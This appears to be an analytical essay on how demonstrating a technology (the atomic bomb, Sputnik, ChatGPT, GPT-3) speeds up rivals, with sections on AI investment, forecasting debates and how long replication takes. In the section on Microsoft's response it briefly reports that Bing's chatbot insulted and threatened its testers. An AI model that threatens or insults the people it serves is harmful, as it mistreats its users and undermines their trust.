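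Flerov's letter probably mattered less than is often claimed. Intelligence had reached Moscow before it, and the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project. His story shows that an observer who knows a field well can learn from what is missing from the published record. But many scientists overlooked results that had been published. Soviet physicists published the value of graphite for reactors in an American journal in 1940, and the German programme, which had wrongly rejected graphite, never noticed. A 1940 American paper on neptunium pointed towards plutonium, but the Soviets made use of it only three years later, after their spies had told them what to look for.

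### Proof, report and espionage

Ord says the Soviets scaled up their programme in 1942, and again right after Hiroshima, because they had learned that a bomb was feasible. The first expansion was much smaller than the second. In 1943 the Soviet programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, while the American one employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944.

By 1944 the Soviet Union had extensive intelligence on uranium work abroad. Kurchatov noted that year that his latest batch of documents ran to about 3,000 pages, but the intelligence did not get him the money he needed. On 29 September he wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, to plead for more support. Beria gave an instruction that same day, according to a letter Merkulov sent him on 2 October, but it was to get more detailed information on the foreign work. The historian David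 Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet leaders distrusted their own intelligence and suspected that some of it was planted.

On 6 August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. President Truman's statement that day gave the project's cost, two billion dollars, and the size of its workforce, so rivals learned both that the bomb worked and roughly what it had taken to build. On 20 August the Soviet government issued a decree that put a special committee under Beria in charge of all atomic work and ordered a search for uranium at home and abroad. Holloway reports that Stalin told Kurchatov in August that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. If so, the bombing led Stalin to see the bomb as both more valuable and more attainable.

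On 12 August, between the bombing and the decree, the American government released the Smyth Report, a public account of the Manhattan Project, its atomic bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, had commissioned it because he expected his scientists to talk once the war ended and wanted them to know what they could discuss and what would get them prosecuted. The report covered isotope separation (sorting the explosive form of uranium from the common one), reactors and plutonium, but left out implosion, the difficult technique for setting off a plutonium bomb.

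Ord judges that the Smyth Report would have helped many other programmes greatly but was of little use to the Soviets, who mostly knew its contents. It did confirm their espionage reports, which were sometimes unreliable. It probably also helped Soviet engineers who could not see the secret intelligence, a use Ord doesn't discuss. They could read the Russian translation, which the Soviet government printed in tens of thousands of copies, according to Holloway.

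The Soviets learned only one new fact from the Smyth Report, and the Americans revealed it by accident. The first printing included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which waste products suppress the reaction. The Americans removed the sentence from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, found the deletion, and concluded that the problem was important.

Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviets usually fall between one and two years. Much of the saving came from learning of the plutonium route in March 1943, but without spies they could have read about it in the Smyth Report in August 1945. The savings from espionage and from the report therefore overlap and should not be added together. Some of the best stolen material arrived after Hiroshima. Ord dates the machinist David Greenglass's information on the explosive lenses for implosion to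 September 1945, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs's very detailed description of the bomb to October.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, largely a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. In September 1951 it tested a lighter, more powerful bomb of its own design, which suggests that it would have had a working weapon by about then without the stolen blueprint. That fits the usual estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years.

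The Soviets were also short of uranium. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tons, and in 1943 they had a couple of tons. Kurchatov said the uranium that Soviet forces captured in Germany brought forward the start of the first plutonium reactor by about a year. That may be as much time as all the spying saved.

The timing gives a rough way to separate the three causes. Espionage before August 1945 gave Soviet scientists a method, but their leaders kept the programme small. Within two weeks of the bombing, it had the resources of the state. The Smyth Report can't account for much of that change, since it contained little that was new to Moscow. Proof that the bomb worked seems to have led Soviet leaders to fund the programme, and espionage then made the money go further. But the effect of the proof can't be fully isolated, because the end of the war also freed people and factories that Stalin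 could not have spared in 1944.

The reaction of a group of German physicists shows more clearly the effect of proof alone. The British had interned ten of them, including Werner Heisenberg, in a country house and were secretly recording their conversations. On the evening of 6 August, Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima, and he guessed that a bomb would need about a ton of fissile uranium. By 14 August he was lecturing his colleagues with an estimate in the right range. Newspaper reports had helped him, but the main thing he had gained was the certainty that a bomb could work with a small enough amount of uranium.

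### What the Franck Report forecast

Some of the scientists who built the bomb had predicted an arms race. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a report on the weapon's political consequences. Its best-known judgement, reproduced in a book excerpt on the publisher Macmillan's website, is that no other kind of warfare gives so heavy an advantage to the aggressor. Any government that believed this would have a strong reason to get the bomb.

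Franck's committee wrote that without an international agreement the arms race would start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of nuclear weapons. It expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the Americans kept working hard. The Soviets tested their first bomb four years after the Americans did, though Groves had thought they might need as many as twenty.

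The committee forecast the date very accurately, but it did not know how much Soviet agents had already taken from the project. Its members reasoned that the basic science was public and that Russian physicists could retrace the American steps within a few years even if the United States tried to hide everything. They would have expected a Soviet bomb without any demonstration, but at a later date. In the earlier model's terms, they saw the Soviet Union as a likely entrant whose timing was uncertain.

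The committee recommended showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in an uninhabited place, hoping this would make an agreement easier. A separate panel of senior scientists considered several kinds of harmless demonstration that June and reluctantly concluded that none would make Japan surrender. According to Ord, Niels Bohr wanted to bring the Soviets in before the bomb was used, so that they would be partners in controlling it, while Edward Teller suggested that using it in war might make peace more likely by helping people see how terrible such weapons were. Most atomic scientists thought use would set a dangerous precedent. Ord assumes that both effects are real and leaves open which is stronger. The effect of any frightening demonstration is similarly uncertain, since some of the audience may want to ban the technology while others want to own it.

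### Sputnik, 1957

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, American rocket engineers learned very little about what was possible. The United States had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to December 1958, and the Soviets had said they would do the same. In September 1956 an American army rocket had come close to the performance needed, but the Eisenhower administration preferred a separate satellite project, Vanguard, partly because it looked less military.

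Sputnik revealed the lifting power of Soviet rockets. It weighed about 84 kilograms, while the first American Vanguard test satellite weighed less than two. Many Westerners had doubted Moscow's announcement in August that it had flown an intercontinental missile, but Sputnik was hard to doubt because anyone with the right radio could hear it.

The army got permission to go ahead in November and launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, just under four months after Sputnik. No country could have designed a satellite launcher from scratch in that time, but the army's engineers already had nearly everything they needed except approval.

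The US government then took steps that people could have thought of without Sputnik. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958 to fund ambitious military research, and NASA, the civilian space agency, opened that October. In September 1958, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters of federal money for education had pushed for it for years with little success, and Sputnik gave them an argument that persuaded reluctant legislators.

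Sputnik accounts for only part of the rise in American space spending that followed. NASA's spending reached about $5.9 billion in 1966, but most of that growth came after President Kennedy decided in 1961 to send people to the Moon. By then the Soviets had put the first man in orbit, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed. President Eisenhower had said within days of Sputnik's launch that it did not increase his worries about national security, but pressure from the public, the press and Congress raised budgets he had been holding down.

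The public also inferred from Sputnik that the Soviets had many missiles. One successful rocket is poor evidence of how many a country has, yet American politicians spent the next few years warning of a "missile gap". The Soviets had chosen not to build large numbers of their early missiles, and in 1961 they had only a handful ready to launch. By then the United States had greatly expanded its own missile force to close the supposed gap. If the audience mistakes one success for a large stockpile, a demonstration can start a race against weapons that do not exist.

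### How long rivals took

| Demonstration | Rival | What the rival had at the time | Time to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought, December 1906 | Germany | Yards already building battleships | 2 years 10 months |
| Dreadnought, December 1906 | United States | Two similar ships authorised | About 3 years |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Soviet Union | A small programme, stolen designs, little uranium | 4 years |
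| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Britain | Scientists who had worked on the American bomb | 7 years |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | United States | A nearly suitable rocket | Under 4 months |

The delays mostly reflect how much each rival still had to build, and knowledge alone does not explain them. British scientists had worked inside the American project and knew more than the Soviets, but Britain took three years longer because its government decided to build a bomb only in 1947 and had much less money. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964. A list of countries that matched a weapon leaves out the capable states Horowitz describes, which preferred an alliance, so it overstates how readily a demonstration leads others to copy it.

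### Where the comparison with AI fails

In all three cases the government that revealed the technology was the first to have it, but a state AI lab would be announcing a result in a field where companies already lead and sell products to the public. Anyone who doubted that large AI models were useful has had years of commercial products to judge by. In most areas a state lab's result would therefore resemble Sputnik more than Hiroshima. It could embarrass a rival or lead to more funding, but it would rarely be the first proof that something was possible.

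An exception would be a capability that no company had shown, such as the ability to do something in weapons science that experts thought was out of reach. Safety teams test for such capabilities.

Rivals also have options with AI that they lacked with the atomic bomb. War on the Rocks points out that governments keep nuclear weapons under strict physical control, whereas AI companies make their money by distributing their products quickly and widely. After Hiroshima, a country that wanted its own bomb had to build one, but a country that wants a capable AI model today can often pay for access to one or download an open-weight model. Many governments therefore have less reason to start their own programme, although those that fear losing access may still want one.

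The size and credibility of the news would also differ. Ord's single bit suits a bomb, which either explodes or doesn't, but most AI results are matters of degree. A lab might report that its model completed 60% of a set of tasks on which the previous best managed 45%. Nobody could doubt Hiroshima, and amateur radio operators picked up Sputnik's signal, but a lab's score is harder for rivals to check. The missile gap suggests that some of them would read too much into it.

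Ord himself warns against using the atomic bomb as a direct guide to AI. In 2022 he noted that the world was not on the brink of total war, that technologies such as AI were not weapons, and that companies and open academic projects might take the place of competing national programmes. His point about weapons seems weaker now that some models can carry out cyberattacks. Companies might react less than governments to a demonstration, since they are not responsible for national defence and may ignore a result that has no customers. But they might also react faster, since they answer to investors, who can move money faster than a ministry.

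Finally, the leading AI companies face smaller physical obstacles than the Soviet Union did. Stalin could order a bomb in August 1945, but his engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors, and the first reactor to produce plutonium in quantity did not start until 1948. The largest AI companies already own or rent the computers they would use to try to match a state lab's result. A demonstration might therefore lead to a copy much sooner than Hiroshima did, even if it changed fewer minds.

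## How much of the AI boom did ChatGPT's release cause?

OpenAI, a San Francisco company with a few hundred employees, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google responded with its own chatbot in less than four months, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb. By the end of March 2023, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Anthropic had all opened chatbots to at least some users.

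The order of events alone can't show whether ChatGPT's release caused the AI boom, as people often claim, because a company that follows another into a market may already have been preparing to enter it. What each company was doing in the autumn of 2022 matters just as much.

### The scramble, month by month

OpenAI's staff expected little from the launch. In a passage from The Atlantic reproduced on Willison's blog (2023), employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, one of the fastest consumer launches in history according to *The race of the AI labs heats up* (The Economist, February 2023).

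The bank UBS estimated from Similarweb's traffic data that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and about 13 million visitors a day, more than twice as many as in December. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, reports that by November ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users and 2 million developers were building on OpenAI's models. The two user figures aren't directly comparable, because the January one is an outside estimate and includes anyone who visited even once that month.

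Google reacted within weeks. In December the New York Times reported that the company saw chatbots as a "code red" threat to its search business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). A month later, Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) reported that the two founders, who had stepped back in 2019, had met executives to discuss AI strategy. Google hoped to launch more than 20 new products that year and a version of its search engine with a chatbot, according to Kowatek's *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight*, a repost of an Ars Technica article.

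Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said that he had not used the phrase "code red" himself, though Fortune (2023) noted that he did not deny the alarm. Other accounts, including ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* and Goldman's (2025) *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, report that he sounded the alarm himself. Most of these stories go back to the New York Times, so their agreement is little stronger evidence than a single report.

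Google's response is firmer evidence. Researchers at DeepMind, its sister laboratory, told The Economist that they were moving resources from the games and science they were known for into language models. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard. An advertisement for it contained a false claim about the James Webb telescope, and on 8 February shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about 8%, cutting its value by roughly $100 billion. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

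Microsoft had moved first. On 23 January it announced a new investment in OpenAI, which the press put at $10 billion, and on 7 February it added an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. Testers soon got the Bing chatbot to insult and threaten them, so Microsoft limited the length of conversations. In April the New York Times reported that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones. This put at risk a Google contract that Fortune valued at $3 billion a year, but Samsung stayed with Google.

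In China, Baidu showed its Ernie Bot on 16 March with recorded rather than live demonstrations, and its Hong Kong shares fell that day. The chatbot did not open to the general public until 31 August, after regulators had approved a first group of chatbots. Alibaba, SenseTime and iFlytek had all launched models that spring, and the brokerage CLSA counted at least 130 large language models in China by July. In November Robin Li, who runs Baidu and had a leading position to protect, complained that the country was wasting resources by training so many similar models, and CLSA's count supports his complaint.

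### The money, before and after

In 2022, investors put $2.7 billion into startups working on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other material) across 110 deals, according to The Economist. In the first three quarters of 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic together received $14 billion and other generative-AI startups more than $7.4 billion, according to PitchBook data that Azoulay and colleagues cite. That nine-month total is about eight times the figure for all of 2022, though the two sources may define the sector differently. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI probably accounts for nearly half of the 2023 total.

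Wider measures moved much less.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for generative-AI startups | $2.7 billion | Over $21 billion in nine months |
| Private investment in all AI companies | About $100 billion | About $96 billion |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $150 billion | About $150 billion |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter ending the next January | $3.6 billion | $18.4 billion |

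The second row comes from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, and the last two come from the companies' accounts. Total private investment in AI fell slightly in 2023, so some of the new investment in chatbots must have replaced investment in other kinds of AI company. Rising interest rates had made investors cautious about startups, and without ChatGPT the total might have fallen further.

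The four big companies spent no more on buildings and equipment in 2023 than in 2022. Amazon's cuts to warehouse spending after the pandemic hide some growth in spending on computers. But the large increase came in 2024. By 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion in a single year, according to Tom's Hardware.

Spending on chips rose sooner. On 24 May 2023 Nvidia, which makes most of the processors for training AI models, forecast quarterly sales of $11 billion, about 50% more than analysts expected, and its shares rose 24% the next day. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, attribute the later surge in chip spending and data-centre construction to the computing needed to train the models and answer users' requests. If so, part of ChatGPT's effect on spending came simply from the computing needed to serve its 100 million users.

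Another test is an event study, which compares how different shares move around the date of some news. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, 2023) sorted American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do or assist. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the companies with the most exposed workforces earned returns about 0.4 percentage points a day higher than those with the least. Investors evidently learned something from the release, but the study measures what they thought AI would do for companies that use it, and doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone to build a model.

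The fall in Alphabet's share price in February is even harder to interpret. Investors may have been reacting to Bard's mistake, to Microsoft's new search engine or to signs that Google was rushing.

### What ChatGPT proved

Competitors already knew before ChatGPT's release that large language models worked. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, an earlier model, since 2020, and had dropped the waiting list for developers a year before ChatGPT appeared. Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA, and in 2017 had published the transformer, the design all these systems use.

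In early 2023 The Economist compared ChatGPT with LaMDA, Google's unreleased chatbot, with the help of a Google engineer. LaMDA answered five of ten problems from an American mathematics competition correctly, and ChatGPT answered three. On ten reading questions for school-leavers, ChatGPT scored nine and LaMDA seven. Both gave uneven dating advice. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT's mathematics, LaMDA still beat it by two points on ten new questions, but ChatGPT drew level when the testers allowed a second try. The test was small, but its results fit the view of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who told the magazine that nobody was ahead of anybody else "by more than two to six months".

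The new information in ChatGPT's release was that the public wanted a chatbot. In the investment threshold described earlier, a company that had tried GPT-3 already had a high p, its belief that such a product could be built. The release changed its estimate of V, the value of the prize. Suppose the company puts p at 0.95, its own chance of success if the product is feasible at one half, and the cost at 30. It then needs a prize worth more than 63. If it guesses that the chatbot market is worth 50, it stays out, and no further proof of feasibility would change its mind. If a hundred million users persuade it that the market is worth 100, it invests.

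ChatGPT also reduced the reputational risk of releasing a chatbot. Two weeks before its release, Meta had put Galactica, a language model for scientists, online and taken it down after three days because users showed how fluently it made things up. Google's managers worried that people who trusted its search results would be less forgiving of a chatbot's errors than a startup's customers would be. The Economist pointed out that OpenAI had more freedom to release products because it had few existing revenues to protect. ChatGPT's success showed that a chatbot could make embarrassing mistakes and still be enormously popular, and it meant that Google could now lose customers by waiting.

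ChatGPT's release also revealed some technical progress. One user had tried an earlier OpenAI model in small Turing tests, which check whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and found it unimpressive. On the day ChatGPT was released, the same user noticed that it was much better at dialogue. People inside the large laboratories would have been less surprised.

The release did not prove that the business would be profitable. OpenAI began charging for a premium version only in February 2023. Two years later, Baily and colleagues cited a McKinsey survey in which 80% of companies using generative AI reported no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Investors saw that people would use a free chatbot and inferred that the industry would be profitable. That inference went far beyond the evidence, as did the American public's when it inferred a Soviet missile fleet from one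 satellite. OpenAI's later revenues suggest that the investors' guess was more accurate than the public's.

### Who was already on the way

Many of the companies that rushed to respond to ChatGPT had already committed to AI before its release. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022, over a month before ChatGPT, that it was in advanced talks to invest more. The release may have raised the price or sped up the deal, but it can't have started the negotiation. This matters for the figures above because the Microsoft deal is the largest item in them.

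Venture investors had also begun putting large sums into AI before ChatGPT's release. In October 2022 Stability AI, which makes image generators, and Jasper, which sold a writing tool based on OpenAI's models, each raised over $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion or more. That month the US government also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, so competition between the two governments was well under way.

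Baidu had been publishing language models under the Ernie name since 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, had built Wu Dao 2.0, which it described as the world's biggest language model. Chinese researchers therefore already knew that such models were possible, but Baidu's directors may have needed a reason to offer one to the public.

New companies are the most likely cases of a real demonstration effect. Moonshot AI, Baichuan, 01.AI and DeepSeek all started in China in 2023, as did Mistral in France and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States. Some of their founders had long experience in AI and might have started companies anyway. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had reportedly acquired about 10,000 Nvidia chips before ChatGPT was released. But 130 Chinese models probably would not have appeared by July 2023 if nobody had shown there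 was a market for them.

The evidence suggests that ChatGPT led large companies to act on their existing plans sooner and drew in many smaller companies. Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued in early 2023 over how much sooner the large companies had acted.

### The ten-billion-dollar argument

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) there. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. Eight weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended that work against the charge that it had sped up the development of dangerous AI.

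Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano posted, replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to something like $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. In his view, it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He mostly credited RLHF, because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and because no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own version.

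Christiano had a different explanation for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had made it easy to access and designed it to talk directly to ordinary users, while earlier models were for developers. People had also greatly underestimated both GPT-3 and the improvements since then, until the release showed them what the models could do. He thought they would have found out sooner or later, probably when OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4. He accepted that releasing ChatGPT might have been a very destructive decision, but he wouldn't count the $10 billion as money that would otherwise never have arrived. He argued that it was better to measure how much money had arrived earlier because of the release, and how much earlier.

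He also doubted that the effect was as large as claimed. If ChatGPT deserved credit for $10 billion, then GPT-3, the invention of the transformer, Google's early reluctance to build bigger language models, and Microsoft's willingness to invest would also deserve credit on that scale. He suspected that all these effects would add up to many times the amount there was to explain.

Habryka started from a guess that total investment in AI in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google, would be between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought this total varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. Products would then explain between $50 billion and $125 billion of the variation. The $10 billion was between 8% and 20% of that, which he considered a plausible share for the most successful AI product so far.

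Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. On that definition he was probably happy to agree, since $10 billion would be an increase of only 2% to 5%. He also withdrew part of his objection about adding up, because the variances of independent causes add but the sizes of their effects don't. If investment typically differs from its expected level by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² equals 100².

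Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner the ChatGPT release would bring artificial general intelligence. Christiano guessed that a 2% to 5% increase in total investment might bring it forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he put the effect of the release at one to four weeks, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He believed that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly towards general AI than the average dollar, perhaps with three to five times the effect. He also saw some chance that the release had made a very large difference to the race between companies, and he worried most about the number of new participants.

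All of these numbers are guesses that two people made in an online discussion, and neither claimed they were more than that. Another participant thought Habryka's total was far too high. At a salary of $300,000, with two dollars of equipment for every dollar of pay, $50 billion would employ about 55,000 people, so four large companies could hardly each spend that much on AI in a year. The companies' accounts, published later, support this objection, because their combined capital spending for all purposes was about $150 billion. Habryka's separate guess of $100 billion for startups was close to Stanford's figure for private investment in all AI. Lowering Habryka's total would also increase Christiano's estimate of the speed-up, because $10 billion would be a larger share of the smaller total.

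OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT, which gives a way to check the argument about timing. If GPT-4 would have caused the same stir by itself, ChatGPT started the scramble at most 15 weeks early. It would have brought AI progress forward by less than that, since the large companies' spending didn't jump until 2024 and laboratories can't turn money into better models immediately. That favours Christiano's range, or the bottom of Habryka's.

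But OpenAI might have released GPT-4 only to developers, as it had GPT-3, and fewer people would have noticed. It might also have waited longer to release it. Still, Anthropic, Google and a startup called Character.AI all had chatbots by the autumn of 2022, and any of them could have shown people what AI could already do. I think it's unlikely that the boom would have started more than a year later.

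Christiano and Habryka never agreed about RLHF. Their disagreement matters more for the method's reputation than for the effect of ChatGPT's release. Habryka treated Bing's threatening chatbot as a natural experiment, because some observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly.

They also differed on whether earlier attention was a bad thing. Christiano thought that underestimating a capability for longer leaves an overhang of unused progress, which is released suddenly when people find out. Slower spending now would mean faster growth later from a lower base. He preferred a gradual rise, since most useful safety work would happen on systems close to the dangerous ones. The same would apply to a state lab that kept its results quiet for years and then announced them all at once. Habryka feared that governments would find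 AI much harder to regulate with both Microsoft and Google committed. Events in 2023 partly favoured Christiano, at least in the short run. Britain set up the taskforce that became AISI that year, and in July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned American senators about AI that could cause large-scale destruction.

### What OpenAI's forecasters predicted

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, has a short section on "acceleration risk", the company's term for the risk that races between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before launching GPT-4.

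The company recruited forecasters for their results in competitive forecasting rather than their knowledge of the AI industry, and asked them how changing the timing, publicity or commercial terms of the release would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that either delaying the release a further six months or publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce acceleration.

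OpenAI published no numbers from the exercise, so readers can't tell whether the forecasters expected a large reduction or a trivial one. No one can score the predictions either, because only one version of the launch took place. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, and the launch was hardly quiet. It introduced GPT-4 with a livestreamed demonstration and exam results that included a high mark on the bar exam.

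OpenAI added a qualification that is more useful than the forecasts. It had learned from recent deployments that quiet publicity does little to limit acceleration when the capabilities are both new and easy to use. The description fits ChatGPT, though OpenAI didn't name it. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT so quietly that many of its own employees missed the launch, and users publicized it. While OpenAI was holding GPT-4 back for safety work begun in August 2022, it released a weaker model in a form anyone could use, which set off the scramble.

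A separate evaluation concluded that GPT-4's effect on other countries would most likely come through greater demand for competing products abroad. That is roughly what happened in China, where OpenAI did not offer its services and local companies competed to fill the gap. OpenAI also listed conditions that could speed this up, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, scientists passing on unwritten know-how, and existing export-control agreements. It didn't explain why it included export-control agreements, but a country that expects to lose access to foreign technology has a reason to develop its own. OpenAI called its approach to these forecasts experimental.

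### Why Anthropic held back Claude

Anthropic could have gone first. Former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded it in 2021, and it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress, and tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier abilities even without publishing the methods. It says Anthropic therefore used Claude for safety research and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. Claude opened to customers on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

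Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 is the clearest case of an AI company withholding a result because of its demonstration effect. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, a profile in TIME, reported that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, made the decision to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In 2024, Amodei said he suspected that he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. The market had rewarded the company that took the risk, and Perrigo wrote that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

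In 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's delay as a costly signal, a way of showing commitment by giving something up. The paper contrasted the delay with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred. This comparison reportedly displeased Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

It is less certain whether Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude slowed anyone down. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI staff heard in the autumn of 2022 that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and that executives hurried ChatGPT out partly for that reason. A participant in the forum debates had earlier estimated about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If that is right, Claude had a demonstration effect on the rival best placed to respond, even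 though Anthropic had withheld it and the public had never heard of it.

In February 2026 Amodei told a podcast that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay, and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result, according to NDTV. A few months is about the time between the decision and ChatGPT's release, so his estimate holds only if Claude would have set off the same scramble at once. It might not have, since Anthropic had about 50 employees and no consumer product, and OpenAI's own staff had failed to predict the effect ChatGPT would have. His estimate is compatible with Christiano's one to four weeks, because Amodei was counting the delay to the start of a race and Christiano the delay to its end.

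## How fast do others reproduce a model they have only seen demonstrated?

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and showed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In both cases most rivals had nothing comparable and had to build it, so these models are useful guides to how long imitation takes. The chatbots that followed ChatGPT are a poor guide because several companies had one ready before OpenAI launched its own.

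Replication lag is the time between one group first demonstrating a capability and another group matching it. Both ends can be hard to date. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a language model better than GPT-3, in December 2020 but announced it only a year later. Gopher's lag behind GPT-3 is about seven months if measured to the end of training and about 18 if measured to the announcement. A government that relied on public news would have overestimated OpenAI's lead by almost a year.

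Researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. In 2022 case studies for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier traced how models like GPT-3 spread. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if its developer had used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI, or more. To count as a strict replication, a model had to have the same design, be trained from scratch, and score within 2% of the original on the same tests. His summary, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, names Meta as the only group that set out to do this and succeeded. Meta's OPT-175B came out 23 months after GPT-3, and some users thought even that model was clearly worse than GPT-3 at practical tasks.

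### What it took to match GPT-3

Most groups changed GPT-3's language, size or training recipe rather than trying to copy it exactly, partly because a new result gets more attention than a copy.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Months from GPT-3's paper to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 | 14 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 16 |
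| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 18 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 | 22 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 | 23 |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international collaboration | 176 | 25 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, China | 130 | 26 |

Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* warned that having more parameters did not necessarily make several of these models better. Huawei's PanGu-α had 200 billion parameters, but its developers apparently trained it too little to benefit from them.

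OpenAI showed with GPT-3 that making a familiar kind of model much bigger gave it new abilities. Cottier concluded that this insight was the main thing DeepMind and Google had lacked, since they already had the engineers, data and chips. DeepMind, which had been paying more attention to scale, passed GPT-3 in seven months, while Google took about 18. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", but a former Google engineer called it an engineering feat rather than a surprise.

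Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 brought both companies' work forward by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. He started from an estimate that GPT-3 had arrived about 11 months ahead of the trend in computing power, then reduced it because some insiders had expected the model. He could not separate the effect of the paper from the effects of inside knowledge and later publicity.

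GPT-3 got little publicity at first. OpenAI had deliberately made the paper dull and published it without its usual blog post, and Google searches for the model stayed at 1% to 2% of their eventual peak for six weeks. Searches rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when developers with early access began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software. Cottier ranked publicity first among the factors that sped up imitation, ahead of donated computing power and shared code, though he was very unsure whether it had changed any particular laboratory's plans.

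OpenAI also revealed more about GPT-3 than the fact that such a model was possible. Its paper described the design and training, and an earlier paper, from January 2020, had set out how performance improves with scale, so anyone who read both had no major scientific problem left to solve.

They still had to split the model across many chips, because no single chip can hold a model of that size. Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, a program for training models this way, in September 2019, and in April 2021 its researchers explained how to extend the method to thousands of chips. The teams behind OPT-175B, Jurassic-1 and BLOOM all used Megatron-LM, as did EleutherAI, a volunteer research group whose lead engineer found it frustrating to work with but very fast. OpenAI had kept its own training software private, so Nvidia's release gave these teams a tool that a demonstration alone would not have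 provided.

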